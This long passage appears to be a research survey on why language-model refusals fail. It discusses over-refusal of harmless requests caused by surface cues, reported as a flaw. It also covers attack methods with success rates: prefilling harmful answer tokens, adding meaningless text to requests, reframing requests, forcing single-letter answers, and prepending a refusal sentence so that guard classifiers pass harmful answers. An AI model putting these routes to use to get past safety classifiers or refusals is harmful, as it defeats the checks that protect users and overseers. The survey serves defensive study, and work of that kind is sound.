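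Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model propose surface patterns and kept those whose correlation with a label held up in a separate part of the data. They then edited examples to remove each pattern while keeping the meaning, and measured how the classifier's prediction changed. The classifier BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns they tested, and RoBERTa depended on six. In a sentiment task, they found no pattern that the classifier depended on, although some correlated with the labels.

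So a full case for brittle refusals needs a predictive cue, an allowed change that reverses it, and evidence that the model's refusals depend on the cue. Few studies of surface cues provide all three.

### Harmless wording that leads to refusals

A harmful request usually contains harmless parts. Someone who asks how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents is also asking how to get documents out of a filing cabinet. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, suspected that safety training also teaches a model to refuse these harmless parts, which they call refusal triggers. To extract the triggers, they had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request to leave only the harmless content, and kept the result if GPT-4o answered it.

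They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that refused very little, using a weighted sum of two losses:

loss = α × (loss on refusing harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on answering harmless ones)

Before training, the model refused 3.6% of the triggers. After training with α at 1, it refused all of them, but this is weak evidence because a model trained without any answered requests can minimise its loss by refusing everything. With α at 0.2, which gave harmless examples most of the weight, it still refused 71.4%.

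Xue and colleagues also reworded the triggers in stages. With α at 0.2, the model refused 70.6% of versions that kept the same content in different words, 64.3% of those that could omit one detail, and 45.4% of those that could omit several. Rewording that preserves the meaning is the change the translated definition allows, and it made almost no difference. The model seems to have associated refusal with the subject of a request more than with its exact words, which is a mistake but not brittleness.

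In another test, Xue and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and gave it ordinary user requests. For each request, they measured how similar the last token's activation, from layer 15 onwards, was to the activations of the closest triggers. The harmless requests that the model refused were closer to the triggers than the ones it answered. Xue and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that triggers cause over-refusal. A simpler explanation is that the last token's activation in later layers may already reflect the decision to refuse. If so, any other request the model was about to refuse would look similar to the triggers, because it refused about 95% of them.

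Their change to the training data is more informative. They fine-tuned the uncensored Llama 3 model with either about 22,000 general harmless requests or only 248 harmless ones they had built from the triggers.

| Test | Before training | With general harmless requests | With trigger-matched requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Grade-school maths problems refused | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
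| Harmless requests that seem risky refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

Training on the matched requests greatly reduced over-refusal but led to a few more answers to harmful requests. The reduction depended heavily on how similar the harmless training examples were to the harmful ones. When Xue and colleagues used versions less similar to the triggers, refusals of ordinary user requests rose again, to between 55% and 60%.

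The result on maths problems is hard to explain with triggers alone, because these problems rarely share content with harmful requests. The model may instead have learned to answer requests that resemble the general harmless set and refuse everything else. Training on matched examples makes that rule useless, since the harmless and harmful requests then look alike. The model would still be relying on a superficial pattern, but one it associates with harmless requests.

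### Alarming words and chat formatting

Before a request reaches a chat model, software wraps it in a template, a set of markers that show where each turn of the conversation starts. The template does not indicate whether the request is harmful. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied both this template and sensitive words such as "exploit", which are common in safety data but also have legitimate uses. The models they studied were reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

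After supervised safety training, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model withstood 99.0% of the harmful requests in one test with the template in place, and 77.7% of the same requests without it. The gap averaged 12.8 percentage points across three tests. Over-refusal rose from 1.7% before safety training to 48.7% after it, and reinforcement learning raised it to 74.3%.

Liu and colleagues also tracked these measures during reinforcement learning. In the first 40 steps, the template gap and over-refusal both grew. From step 40 to step 100, the template gap narrowed while over-refusal kept rising, which they interpret as the model relying less on formatting and more on sensitive words. After that, the reward was close to its maximum. They call this gradient starvation, meaning that the model gets nearly all the reward early on by using simple cues and then has only a weak signal for learning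 about intent.

To find the words that mattered most, they masked one word at a time in a harmful request and measured the effect on a known refusal:

sensitivity of a word = |average change in the log-probability of the refusal's tokens|

They then tried two remedies. To reduce the model's reliance on sensitive words, they wrote harmless requests containing the most sensitive ones and trained the model to answer them helpfully. To reduce its reliance on formatting, they trained it to give the same safe response when it could not attend to the template. They tested each remedy alone and both together. The results below are for the 7-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning.

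| Training | Average template gap | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.5 points | 74.3% |
| With the remedy for words | 12.9 points | 28.7% |
| With the remedy for formatting | 2.6 points | 70.0% |
| With both | 3.6 points | 31.0% |

Each remedy mainly affected the problem it was designed for, which suggests that the two cues are partly separate. But the remedy for words also nearly doubled the template gap, so the model may have relied more on formatting when words became less reliable. A developer who removes one surface cue could make the model rely more on another.

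Two other results weaken the case. When Liu and colleagues chose the words for the harmless requests at random, supervised training reduced over-refusal from 48.7% to 35.3%, compared with 28.0% for the most sensitive words. About two thirds of the benefit didn't depend on using the most sensitive words. One of the models, Qwen3-4B, had an average template gap of 13.8 points before their safety training and 13.5 points after ordinary reinforcement learning, so this training did not create the model's dependence on the template.

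If surface cues help jailbreaks succeed, a model that relies on them less should be harder to attack. Liu and colleagues tested this with three automated attacks, one that adds meaningless text and two that repeatedly reframe the request. With both remedies, the 7-billion-parameter model withstood an average of 91.7% of attacks after supervised training, up from 82.7%, and 97.7% after reinforcement learning, up from 92.7%. But the supervised model's score on the main safety tests fell from 90.2% to 86.1%.

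Golchin and Wetter (2026) report in *Intent Laundering* that models answered most requests from standard safety tests once the overtly alarming wording was removed. However, the rewriting also moved requests into invented settings, which may have changed what was being asked.

### Guard models as a closer test

Many companies pair their chat model with a guard model, a separate classifier that judges whether a request or an answer is harmful. Of the safety systems for language models, it most resembles an image classifier. Unlike a chat model, it learns from labelled examples, its final output is a label from a short list, and human annotations can settle whether that label is right. The correct label also stays the same when researchers insert a sentence into an answer and leave the harmful content untouched.

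Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, began with the training data. One widely used dataset, WildGuardMix, contains 21,286 answers to harmful requests. Of these, 10,651 are refusals, all labeled "unharmful". In another, GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". This imbalance probably arises because developers often collect safe answers from models that refuse and harmful answers from models without safety training. But an answer can contain a refusal and still give harmful help.

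Feng and colleagues then added a one-sentence refusal to the start of 282 harmful answers. They tried three such refusals and counted a failure if any changed the guard's label from harmful to unharmful. As a control, they did the same with three sentences that were not refusals.

| Guard model | Trained on the unbalanced data? | Failures with a refusal | Failures with a control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
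| WildGuard 7B | Yes | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | Yes | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | Yes | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | No | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | No | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard had caught only 67.4% of the harmful answers before the refusals were added, so it lost more than half of its correct detections. The two Nemotron guards were trained on data with a wider variety of safe answers, and adding a refusal harmed their detection hardly more than adding any other sentence. The guards differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that the data caused the difference. Guards from the LlamaGuard3 and Qwen3Guard families, whose training data are not public, shared WildGuard's weakness to varying degrees.

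This comes close to meeting all the requirements. Refusals predict the label in the data, and adding a sentence reverses the cue and changes the guard's verdict without making the answer harmless. But the cue has some meaning. WildGuard never failed when the added text was a fragment of the refusal that did not itself refuse anything. It failed in 7.1% of cases when the text was a bare apology, and in 37.7% when it was a complete apology and refusal. The guard appears to recognise the refusal and then misclassify the answer because of it.

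Feng and colleagues also removed much of this error without retraining. In seven guards, they identified and switched off a small set of internal components that contributed to it. The average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the guards that also label refusals recognised genuine ones about as well as before. The fix was based on refusals at the start of an answer, but it also lowered the average failure rate when the refusal came in the middle or at the end.

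The results apply most directly to systems that judge finished answers. A chat model refuses or complies based on the request and has to write its own answer, so its refusals could still rest on less brittle features.

### "Shortcut" or "non-robust feature"?

People can read all of these cues, such as an alarming word or an apology. Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust image features as brittle and therefore incomprehensible to humans, but the formal definition doesn't require a feature to be invisible. Non-robust image features end up invisible because the attacker may make only tiny changes to the pixels, which leave the visible content alone. Rewording a request can change it visibly without changing its meaning.

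Readable cues are easier to find than invisible image features. An attacker can guess them without access to the model's gradients. A developer can list them, which isn't possible with invisible features, and write training examples that break the correlation, as Liu and colleagues did.

Researchers usually call a cue like this a shortcut, meaning a superficial pattern that helps a model score well in training but isn't what the task is about. The term covers two kinds of cue. Some predict harm only in the training data. For example, "can you help me" may come before many refusals in a safety dataset, but it is almost no evidence that an ordinary user means harm. Other cues, perhaps including words about hacking, may also predict harm in ordinary use and fail only when someone avoids them on purpose. Only the second kind fits the vision account's definition of a non-robust feature.

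Much of the evidence on over-refusal concerns cues that may predict harm only in training data, so "shortcut" is the safer word for most of the findings on chat models. The term "non-robust features" fits guard models better than chat models, at least on data similar to the guard models' training data.

### Over-refusal and jailbreaks as one fault

A model that relies on a cue will refuse harmless requests that contain it and answer harmful requests that lack it, so an attacker can get an answer by leaving the cue out. The cue described earlier is right 95% of the time. If 100 of every 10,000 real requests are harmful, it appears in 95 of the harmful requests and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. A model that refuses whenever the cue appears would then refuse 590 requests, 84% of them harmless.

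Reliance on a cue can make over-refusal and jailbreaks more common at the same time. This differs from the effect of a model being too strict or too lenient. A stricter model refuses more requests, both harmful and harmless, so over-refusal rises as jailbreaks become rarer.

In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) found this pattern in defences against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads while doing a task. They tested Llama 3 on 289 attacks designed to avoid obvious keywords and 61 harmless technical texts that contained security terms. Without the defences, the model refused 82.7% of the attacks and none of the harmless texts. With one defence, it refused 37.4% of the attacks and 70.5% of the harmless texts. With another, it refused 26.7% of the attacks and 24.6% of the harmless texts.

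Li and Zhao blame reliance on keywords. But the first defence also made the model produce unusable output at the first step of 69% of ordinary tasks, so it may have damaged the model more broadly. A version of the second defence that Meta trained for Llama 3.1 lowered the share of attacks refused from 79.6% to 68.0% without increasing over-refusal, so the two problems don't always occur together.

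Studies of harmful requests also give mixed results. Liu and colleagues' remedies reduced over-refusal and improved resistance to three attacks, as one would expect if both problems had the same cause. Xue and colleagues' matched training data also reduced over-refusal, but harmful requests were answered more often, which looks more like a drop in strictness.

Many jailbreaks also leave the harmful request in plain words and add text to it, so every cue for refusal is still there. The view can explain these attacks only if the added text contains cues for answering that outweigh the cues for refusing. *Unleashing the Unseen* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar suggestion, using the terms of Ilyas and colleagues: the meaningless text in such attacks may act as a feature rather than a bug. *Between the Bars*, a study of attacks found with gradients, gives evidence against this.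 It found that the attack text is so unlike ordinary text that simple clustering can separate the two. A pattern that almost never occurs in ordinary requests can't have helped the model classify them. The study did find some structure in the attacks, which tended to resemble the outputs they produced, and it describes them as bugs that induce features.

### What the view predicts

If refusals rest on brittle features of the request, several things should follow.

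- **Internal directions.** The classifier that Ilyas and colleagues describe adds up many features and compares the total with a threshold. A model that refuses in the same way could have a single direction for the final decision, with many separate cues feeding into it. Finding one refusal direction would therefore not count against the view. Changing a cue should move the activation along that direction even when the harmfulness of the request stays the same.
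- **Recognition of harm.** In the strongest version of the view, the cues are all the model has for judging harm, so a successful jailbreak should also make the request register as less harmful inside the model. In a weaker version, the base model already represents harm well, but safety training ties refusal to the cues instead. A jailbreak could then stop the refusal and leave the recognition of harm intact.
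- **Transfer.** Attacks should transfer best between models that learned the same cues. Similar safety data should therefore matter more than a similar network design.
- **Robust training.** Training on reworded requests should make refusals sturdier against the kinds of rewording it covers. It should also have a cost, because the model gives up cues that were useful on ordinary requests, and it may leave other cues in place or strengthen them.

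### The missing relabelling experiment

The strongest evidence that image classifiers rely on brittle features came from classifiers that learned to recognize real classes by training on pictures whose labels looked wrong. Nobody appears to have published the same experiment for refusals.

An experiment could start with a safety-trained model and a balanced set of harmful and harmless requests. For each request, researchers would search for a small allowed change that reversed the model's response, so that it refused the harmless requests and answered the harmful ones. They would then label each altered request with the model's new response. The harmful requests would be labeled "answer" and the harmless ones "refuse", so every label would be wrong to a person.

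They would train a new model on this set and test it on unaltered requests. A model that learned from the visible content would refuse harmless requests and answer harmful ones, so it would get nearly all of them wrong. A score well above 50% could come only from patterns in the changes that also distinguish harmful from harmless requests in ordinary data. Such a score would be strong evidence for non-robust features in the original sense.

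The test's value would depend heavily on how the attack changed the requests. If the attack added a string of meaningless text, the fresh model could learn to recognise such strings, and the ordinary requests in the test would not contain any. A poor score would then be weak evidence about ordinary cues. Replacing words throughout the request would be closer to changing pixels throughout a picture, provided people confirmed that the meaning had stayed the same.

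The fresh model poses a further difficulty, because a base model has already been trained on a lot of text about crime and danger, whereas the image classifiers could learn everything from the relabelled pictures. Training could connect the labels to that knowledge in unexpected ways, so researchers would need to compare the resulting model with one trained on the same wrong labels without the attack. They could sensibly start with a guard model, which only has to output a label, so nobody would need to train a model to write harmful answers.

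A small experiment in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) varied the number and position of keywords in harmless training data and measured how far the behaviour learned from those data carried over to harmful requests. Little carried over when the keywords were at the start of the instruction, which is consistent with the model having learned a narrow shortcut. But the researchers chose the keywords themselves, so the result can't show whether the changes an attack finds are ones that predict harm in ordinary requests.

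## Second view: safety training changes only the start of the answer

If safety training mostly teaches a model how to begin a refusal, it may have little effect once the model has begun an answer without refusing. On this view, refusals are fragile because training mainly changed the start of the answer, regardless of which features of the request the model uses.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave the first full statement of this view in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They call the problem "shallow safety alignment", meaning that safety training changes the base model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of the answer.

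### Comparing two models token by token

To locate the change, Qi and colleagues compared chat models with the base models they came from. They gave both models the same harmful request x and the same first part of a harmful answer, then compared their predictions for the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, here at position t:

Dₜ = Σ P_chat(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) × log [P_chat(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / P_base(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]

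The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions. Suppose the base model gives a refusal word a probability of 10% and the chat model gives it 95%. If we treat all other tokens as a single alternative, the divergence is about 2.0. If the chat model instead gives the word 12%, the divergence is about 0.002.

In both the Llama 2 and Gemma models, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, by Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, reports the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5 within 20 tokens. Training also changed the later predictions, but by less.

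Training can make a harmful answer very rare by changing only the probability of its first token. Suppose training lowers that probability from 50% to 0.1%, but the model still completes the answer 90% of the time once the first token is in place. The probability of the whole answer then falls from 45% to 0.09%. But if the first token is already there, however it got there, the probability of the rest is still 90%.

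Qi and colleagues checked this by supplying the start of a harmful answer, which anyone running an open model can do. Llama 2's chat model then gave harmful answers in 42.1% of cases when they supplied five tokens and in 57.0% when they supplied 40.

### Refusal openings on a base model

The chat models usually began their refusals with the same few phrases. Given 330 harmful requests, Llama 2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

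When Qi and colleagues started a base model's answer with a refusal phrase and let the model continue, the answer was usually harmless. The best of five openings lowered the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for base Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for base Gemma. The worst still lowered it to 16.4% and 14.1%, respectively. The base models had presumably learned from ordinary text that someone who starts to decline usually goes on declining. Safety training could therefore improve a model's test results by making a few opening words more likely.

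These tests used only harmful requests, though. A base model that refused everything after such an opening would have looked just as safe.

### Teaching a model to recover from a bad start

If shallow training is the problem, training that reaches further into the answer should help. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained Llama 2's chat model to refuse straight away, as usual. The other half, they placed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal, so that the model learned to break off. The loss for these examples was

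loss = −log P(refusal | request, first k tokens of the harmful answer)

They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's usefulness. The table shows how often attacks succeeded before and after this training.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer started with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer started with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Meaningless text added to the request (HEx-PHI test set) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
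| Meaningless text added to the request (AdvBench test set) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings (HEx-PHI test set) | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate against an older model on general instructions fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) provide a control for these results, which any extra safety training might have produced. They fine-tuned the same chat model on the same safety data in two ways. After training on plain refusals, the model still gave harmful answers in 80.4% of cases when its answer began with 50 harmful tokens. After training on refusals that followed a harmful start, it did so in 9.0% of cases. The benefit therefore came from training the model to recover from a harmful start.

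Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning that undoes a model's refusals changed the first few tokens most. They then added a penalty that kept the model's predictions close to the original ones, mainly for the first five tokens. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, Llama 2 gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time with the penalty and 88.9% without it. This is good evidence that much of the model's refusing depended on those tokens.

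Recovery training has limits. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) tested a Gemma 2 model with this training on responses whose first 500 tokens were harmful. The model refused to continue 47.0% to 61.3% of the time across four test sets, whereas the ordinary chat model almost never refused. But 50 steps of further fine-tuning on harmless instructions cut the recovery-trained model's refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%.

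Lyu and colleagues add that harmful text in the middle of a refusal can redirect the answer. They propose adversarial training that picks, from several points in an answer, the one where the model is most likely to continue the harm, and trains the model to recover from there. Mid-answer attacks with 50 tokens of harmful text succeeded 3.4% of the time after this training, compared with 22.3% after training on bad starts alone.

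### Why training has its main effect at the start

People usually refuse a request in their first few words, and models learn to imitate refusals written this way. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one cause of shallow safety training. Another is that preference tuning and reinforcement learning usually penalise large departures from the predictions the model made before this training, to protect its other abilities. Changing a few early tokens incurs only a small penalty but can change the whole answer, because later tokens depend on earlier ones.

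In reinforcement learning, the model also learns from answers it has written itself. Qi and colleagues point out that once a model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely writes a harmful opening, so training has few chances to penalise the text that would follow such an opening.

There is a mathematical side to this. In supervised fine-tuning, a model computes a score for every token and converts the scores into probabilities. The strength of the push on the correct token's score is

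push = 1 − P(correct token)

If a base model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.05, the push from training is 0.95. If a later token already has a probability of 0.99 because the refusal is under way, the push is only 0.01. Lyu and colleagues proved that when the later tokens are almost certain from the outset, training leaves the model's predictions for them close to the base model's. In the Llama base models they measured, however, the average probability of later tokens was closer to 0.5 than to 1, so the push on those tokens should be weaker but still present.

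Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reached a stronger conclusion about training that reduces the expected harm of a model's own answers. Let hₜ be the expected harm of the finished answer, given its first t tokens. Young proved that position t contributes an average covariance to the gradient:

contribution of position t = E[Cov(hₜ, ∇ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁))]

Suppose half of a model's answers open with a refusal and turn out harmless, while the other half open with agreement and turn out harmful. After the opening, the expected harm is either 0 or 1, and no later token alters it. The covariance is then zero, so training does not change the later tokens, and more training with the same objective would not help. Young proposes adding a penalty for failing to recover from harmful openings, which gives a theoretical reason to use the kind of examples that Qi and his co-authors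 used.

The proof concerns the training signal from each position. A real model uses the same weights at every position, so a change made for the first tokens can also affect later ones. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* suggests that this happens to some extent.

This 2026 paper measures how much safety training lowers the log-probability of each token in an unsafe answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, the baseline method lowered it by 3.3 on average, which makes a typical token about 27 times less likely (using natural logarithms). A method that trains in stages lowered it by 9.0. The depth of safety training therefore depends on the method, and even the baseline had some effect well into the answer.

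### Openings that refuse everything and openings that discriminate

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first few tokens of the OLMo 3 7B base model's answers to 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests from XSTest, a test set whose safe requests are worded like unsafe ones. An apologetic opening led the model to refuse both kinds, so the low harm rates in the earlier base-model experiment may partly reflect indiscriminate refusal.

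With another opening, the base model reasoned about the request first and refused more selectively, much like the finished assistants in the same family. Wang and colleagues had originally chosen this opening because it improved the model's answers to maths problems. With it, 0.2% of the model's answers to unsafe requests were harmful, compared with 42.4% for an opening that differed only in punctuation and spacing.

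The base model could evidently tell many harmful requests from harmless ones before any safety training, but the first tokens of its answer affected whether it acted on the difference. The gap between two such similar openings also suggests that the model was following associations in its training text more than the meaning of the words. Wang and colleagues tested this directly for maths. They took a training set in which "okay" often introduced written-out reasoning and replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout. When answers opened with "chicken", a model trained on the edited text scored 37.2% on maths problems, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the original text.

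The evidence is less direct for refusals. The two similar openings both moved the model's activations towards those for written-out reasoning, so this shift does not explain why one led to many more harmful answers. Reinforcement learning on maths also changed the model's predictions most within the first two tokens, so this pattern is not specific to safety training.

### Bringing refusal back in mid-answer

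If safety training acts mainly at the start of an answer, signaling a new start partway through should restore refusal. The chat template puts a few markers before each of the model's answers. Without retraining the models, Zhang and colleagues inserted these markers again in the middle of a harmful answer and let the model continue. When the markers came after 500 harmful tokens, Gemma 2 refused between 79.2% and 93.6% of the time across the four test sets, compared with at most 1.3% without them. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens without the markers, but more than 95% of the time with them, even after 500.

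Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on the activations at the inserted markers. In several model families, these probes distinguished harmful from harmless answers with more than 99.5% accuracy and consistently did better than probes on the last token of the answer. The activations thus contained enough information to recognize a harmful answer, but the model kept writing without using it.

The return to the start of an answer may be only part of the explanation. By then, the model had also read hundreds of tokens of harmful answer, which can make the harm clearer than the request did. The probes' task was indeed harder right after the request than further into the answer.

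### When the answer must be a single letter

WMDP is a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Testers usually ask for only the letter of the correct option, which leaves no room for a normal refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) compared this format with open-ended versions of the same questions. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even when they often refused the open-ended ones.

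Epifantsev and colleagues tested which part of the format mattered by tracking the probability that Llama's answer would begin with "I", the first word of 99.5% of its refusals and 1.7% of its other answers. On questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form, this probability was about 0.5 when the prompt listed the options without restricting the answer, and about 0.05 when the prompt asked for only a letter.

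The subject of the question had not changed, so the result supports the idea that refusal depends on how an answer can begin. But the instruction also affected Llama before it wrote anything. A direction in Llama's activation space, called the refusal direction, influences whether it refuses. At one layer, the similarity between Llama's activations and this direction was 0.11 to 0.12 for open-ended questions, about 0.035 for the multiple-choice versions, and about 0.03 for harmless questions. The instruction therefore did more than rule out an opening phrase, and a supporter of the first view could regard it as another format cue.

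Ablation gave some evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing. When Epifantsev and colleagues removed ten of the attention components that most favoured the answer letters, Llama's probability of beginning its answer with "I" rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Removing random components from the same layers had little effect. But the increase was small and did not appear in Qwen3. A single letter also reveals less than a full explanation, so some drop in refusals may be reasonable.

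### Putting the decision before the answer

*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the influence of early tokens. Its model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then states a decision to comply or refuse, and only then replies. In reinforcement learning, the model earns a reward when its final decision fits whether the conversation is known to be harmful, provided it also writes a reply. The harmful training conversations spread a request over several turns, which can make each message look innocent.

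The table shows average results on five sets of multi-turn attacks, and over-refusal on XSTest.

| Model | Measure | Original model | New format only | Format and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Safe replies to attacks | 59.9% | 66.3% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Over-refusal | 10.0% | 8.0% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | Safe replies to attacks | 46.1% | 71.8% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | Over-refusal | 7.2% | 14.8% | 26.4% |

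Training changed the model's predictions throughout the assessment, most of all near the decision, and had less effect on the reply that followed. In a version trained with an outside judge, removing the decision line did more damage than any other change Ma and colleagues tried. Removing the assessment did much less damage.

They argue that their design removes the single weak point that shallow training creates. That seems too strong, because when they overwrote the decision, they could make the reply either safer or less safe. The reply still depends on a few early tokens, although these now come after some reasoning about the request. The attacks also followed fixed scripts and did not adapt to the defence. On the set written by people, the trained Llama model still gave unsafe replies 41.5% of the time.

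### How this differs from brittle features

On the second view, even a model that judged every request correctly could fail once a harmful answer had begun, because it had never learned to stop. The first view's remedy, training on requests that break misleading correlations, might improve how the model starts its answers but would not teach it to recover from a harmful start. Developers would need to train it on different examples of answers or change the training objective.

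Both views could be true of the same model. It might use brittle cues to choose its opening and then be unable to switch between refusing and complying. The second view does not apply to guard models that only output a label, so it cannot explain why some of them labelled harmful answers as safe when they contained a refusal.

The second view is compatible with one refusal direction or several. It suggests that a model will often still detect harm during a successful jailbreak, because safety training changed how its answers begin more than the information it holds. Attacks should transfer between models that begin their answers in similar ways, and robust training should work best when it includes answers that have already become harmful.

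### Attacks that change only the request

Most people who try to jailbreak a chat service can write only the request, not the start of the answer. When a jailbreak works, the model generates the compliant opening itself. A theory about what happens after the opening doesn't seem to explain why the model generates that opening.

Qi and colleagues reply that automated searches for meaningless text usually select text that makes an agreeable opening more likely. This is easier than searching for text that produces a complete harmful answer, and it works because the rest of the answer tends to follow from the opening. Lyu and colleagues similarly describe the added text as changing the state from which the answer begins. If they are right, training a model to return to refusing after an agreeable opening should weaken these attacks, even if the attack text is not in the training data.

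Recovery training does make such attacks less successful. Besides the reductions that Qi's team reported, Bach and colleagues found that it lowered the success rate of one such attack on Llama 2 from 51.0% to 1.6%. Their own method, which penalises tokens that the base model still prefers, lowered it to 0.4%. The success rate before training had a standard deviation of 42.9 percentage points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

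The reply is less convincing for reframed requests. The adversarial training that Lyu and colleagues proposed reduced the success rates of two reframing attacks on Llama 2 to 1.0%, but those rates were only 7.5% and 5.5% before the training. Zhang and colleagues found that one rewording attack on Gemma 2 succeeded 92% of the time against the ordinary chat model and 94% against the model with recovery training. The answer to a reframed request may never resemble the harmful openings in the training examples, so nothing in it would prompt the model to stop. Explaining these attacks requires explaining why the model did not refuse the request at the start.

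## Third view: attacks exploit how models store information

A model might fail to refuse a reworded request because the rewording disturbs its internal signals. Even if the model has learned to base refusals on features that reliably indicate harm, it may store them in a way that lets unrelated features interfere. On this view, the weakness lies in the model's activations and can exist even if the training data contains no misleading cues.

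### Three features in two dimensions

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but a language model probably has to represent many more features than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by giving features directions that are not quite at right angles, which is called superposition. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a network can store far more features this way. However, the features interfere with one another, so activating one also changes the network's readings of others.

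Three features in two dimensions are enough to show the problem. In this made-up example, the directions are 120 degrees apart:

a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation is the sum of the directions of whichever features are present. A later layer can read a feature by multiplying the activation by that feature's direction, number by number, and adding the results. For any two different directions here, this gives −0.5, so

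reading of a = (amount of a) − 0.5 × (amount of b) − 0.5 × (amount of c)

A push along b therefore raises the reading of b and lowers the readings of a and c by half as much.

Suppose that a marks harmful requests, that b and c have nothing to do with harm, and that the model refuses when the reading of a is above 0.25. A harmful request without b or c gives a reading of 1. Adding b lowers it to 0.5, and the model still refuses. Adding both makes the three directions cancel, so the reading is 0 and the model answers. If b and c occur independently, each in 5% of requests, they occur together in only 0.25%, so the model makes few mistakes on ordinary requests, but an attacker can put both into every harmful request.

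In a large model each overlap is much smaller, but there are many more of them:

change in a reading = sum of (overlap × change in the other feature)

If 1,000 features each overlap with the harm feature by 0.05, changing each by 0.02 in the right direction shifts the harm reading by 1.

The model's reading of a could count as a non-robust feature under the definition from Ilyas and colleagues, since an attacker can reverse it with a little more of b and c. But under the brittle-features view, attacks work because the model relies on a cue that predicts harm only until someone changes it, whereas here a is a reliable sign of harm and only its storage is fragile.

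### Experiments on toy networks

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W holds the features' directions, b is an adjustable constant for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which filters out some of the interference. Without superposition, the first row of WᵀW is (1, 0, 0, …), so the first feature's reconstruction depends only on that feature. With superposition, the row looks more like (1, ε, −ε, …), and an attacker can use every small entry to change that reconstruction.

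Elhage and colleagues increased superposition by making the features rarer, and attacked the network with changes of up to 10% of the average input's size. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. More training data would not necessarily help, because the best network for data with rare features may itself use superposition. But they hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since other theories also explain them.

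Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis tested the link between superposition and vulnerability in both directions in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained 30 networks that each compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions, and again found that vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training then made the networks more robust and reduced the number of features per dimension. These networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

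Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, went further and derived the attacks themselves. In their task, each input contains separate evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. Researchers can therefore calculate the true answer after any change. The network compresses the input with a matrix W and reads each class along a direction w. For a given size of change, the one that best favours the target class over the original is proportional to

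Wᵀ(w_target − w_original)

Attacks found by gradient search closely matched this formula, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. This is expected because the gradient in a linear network like this one must point roughly in the direction the formula gives.

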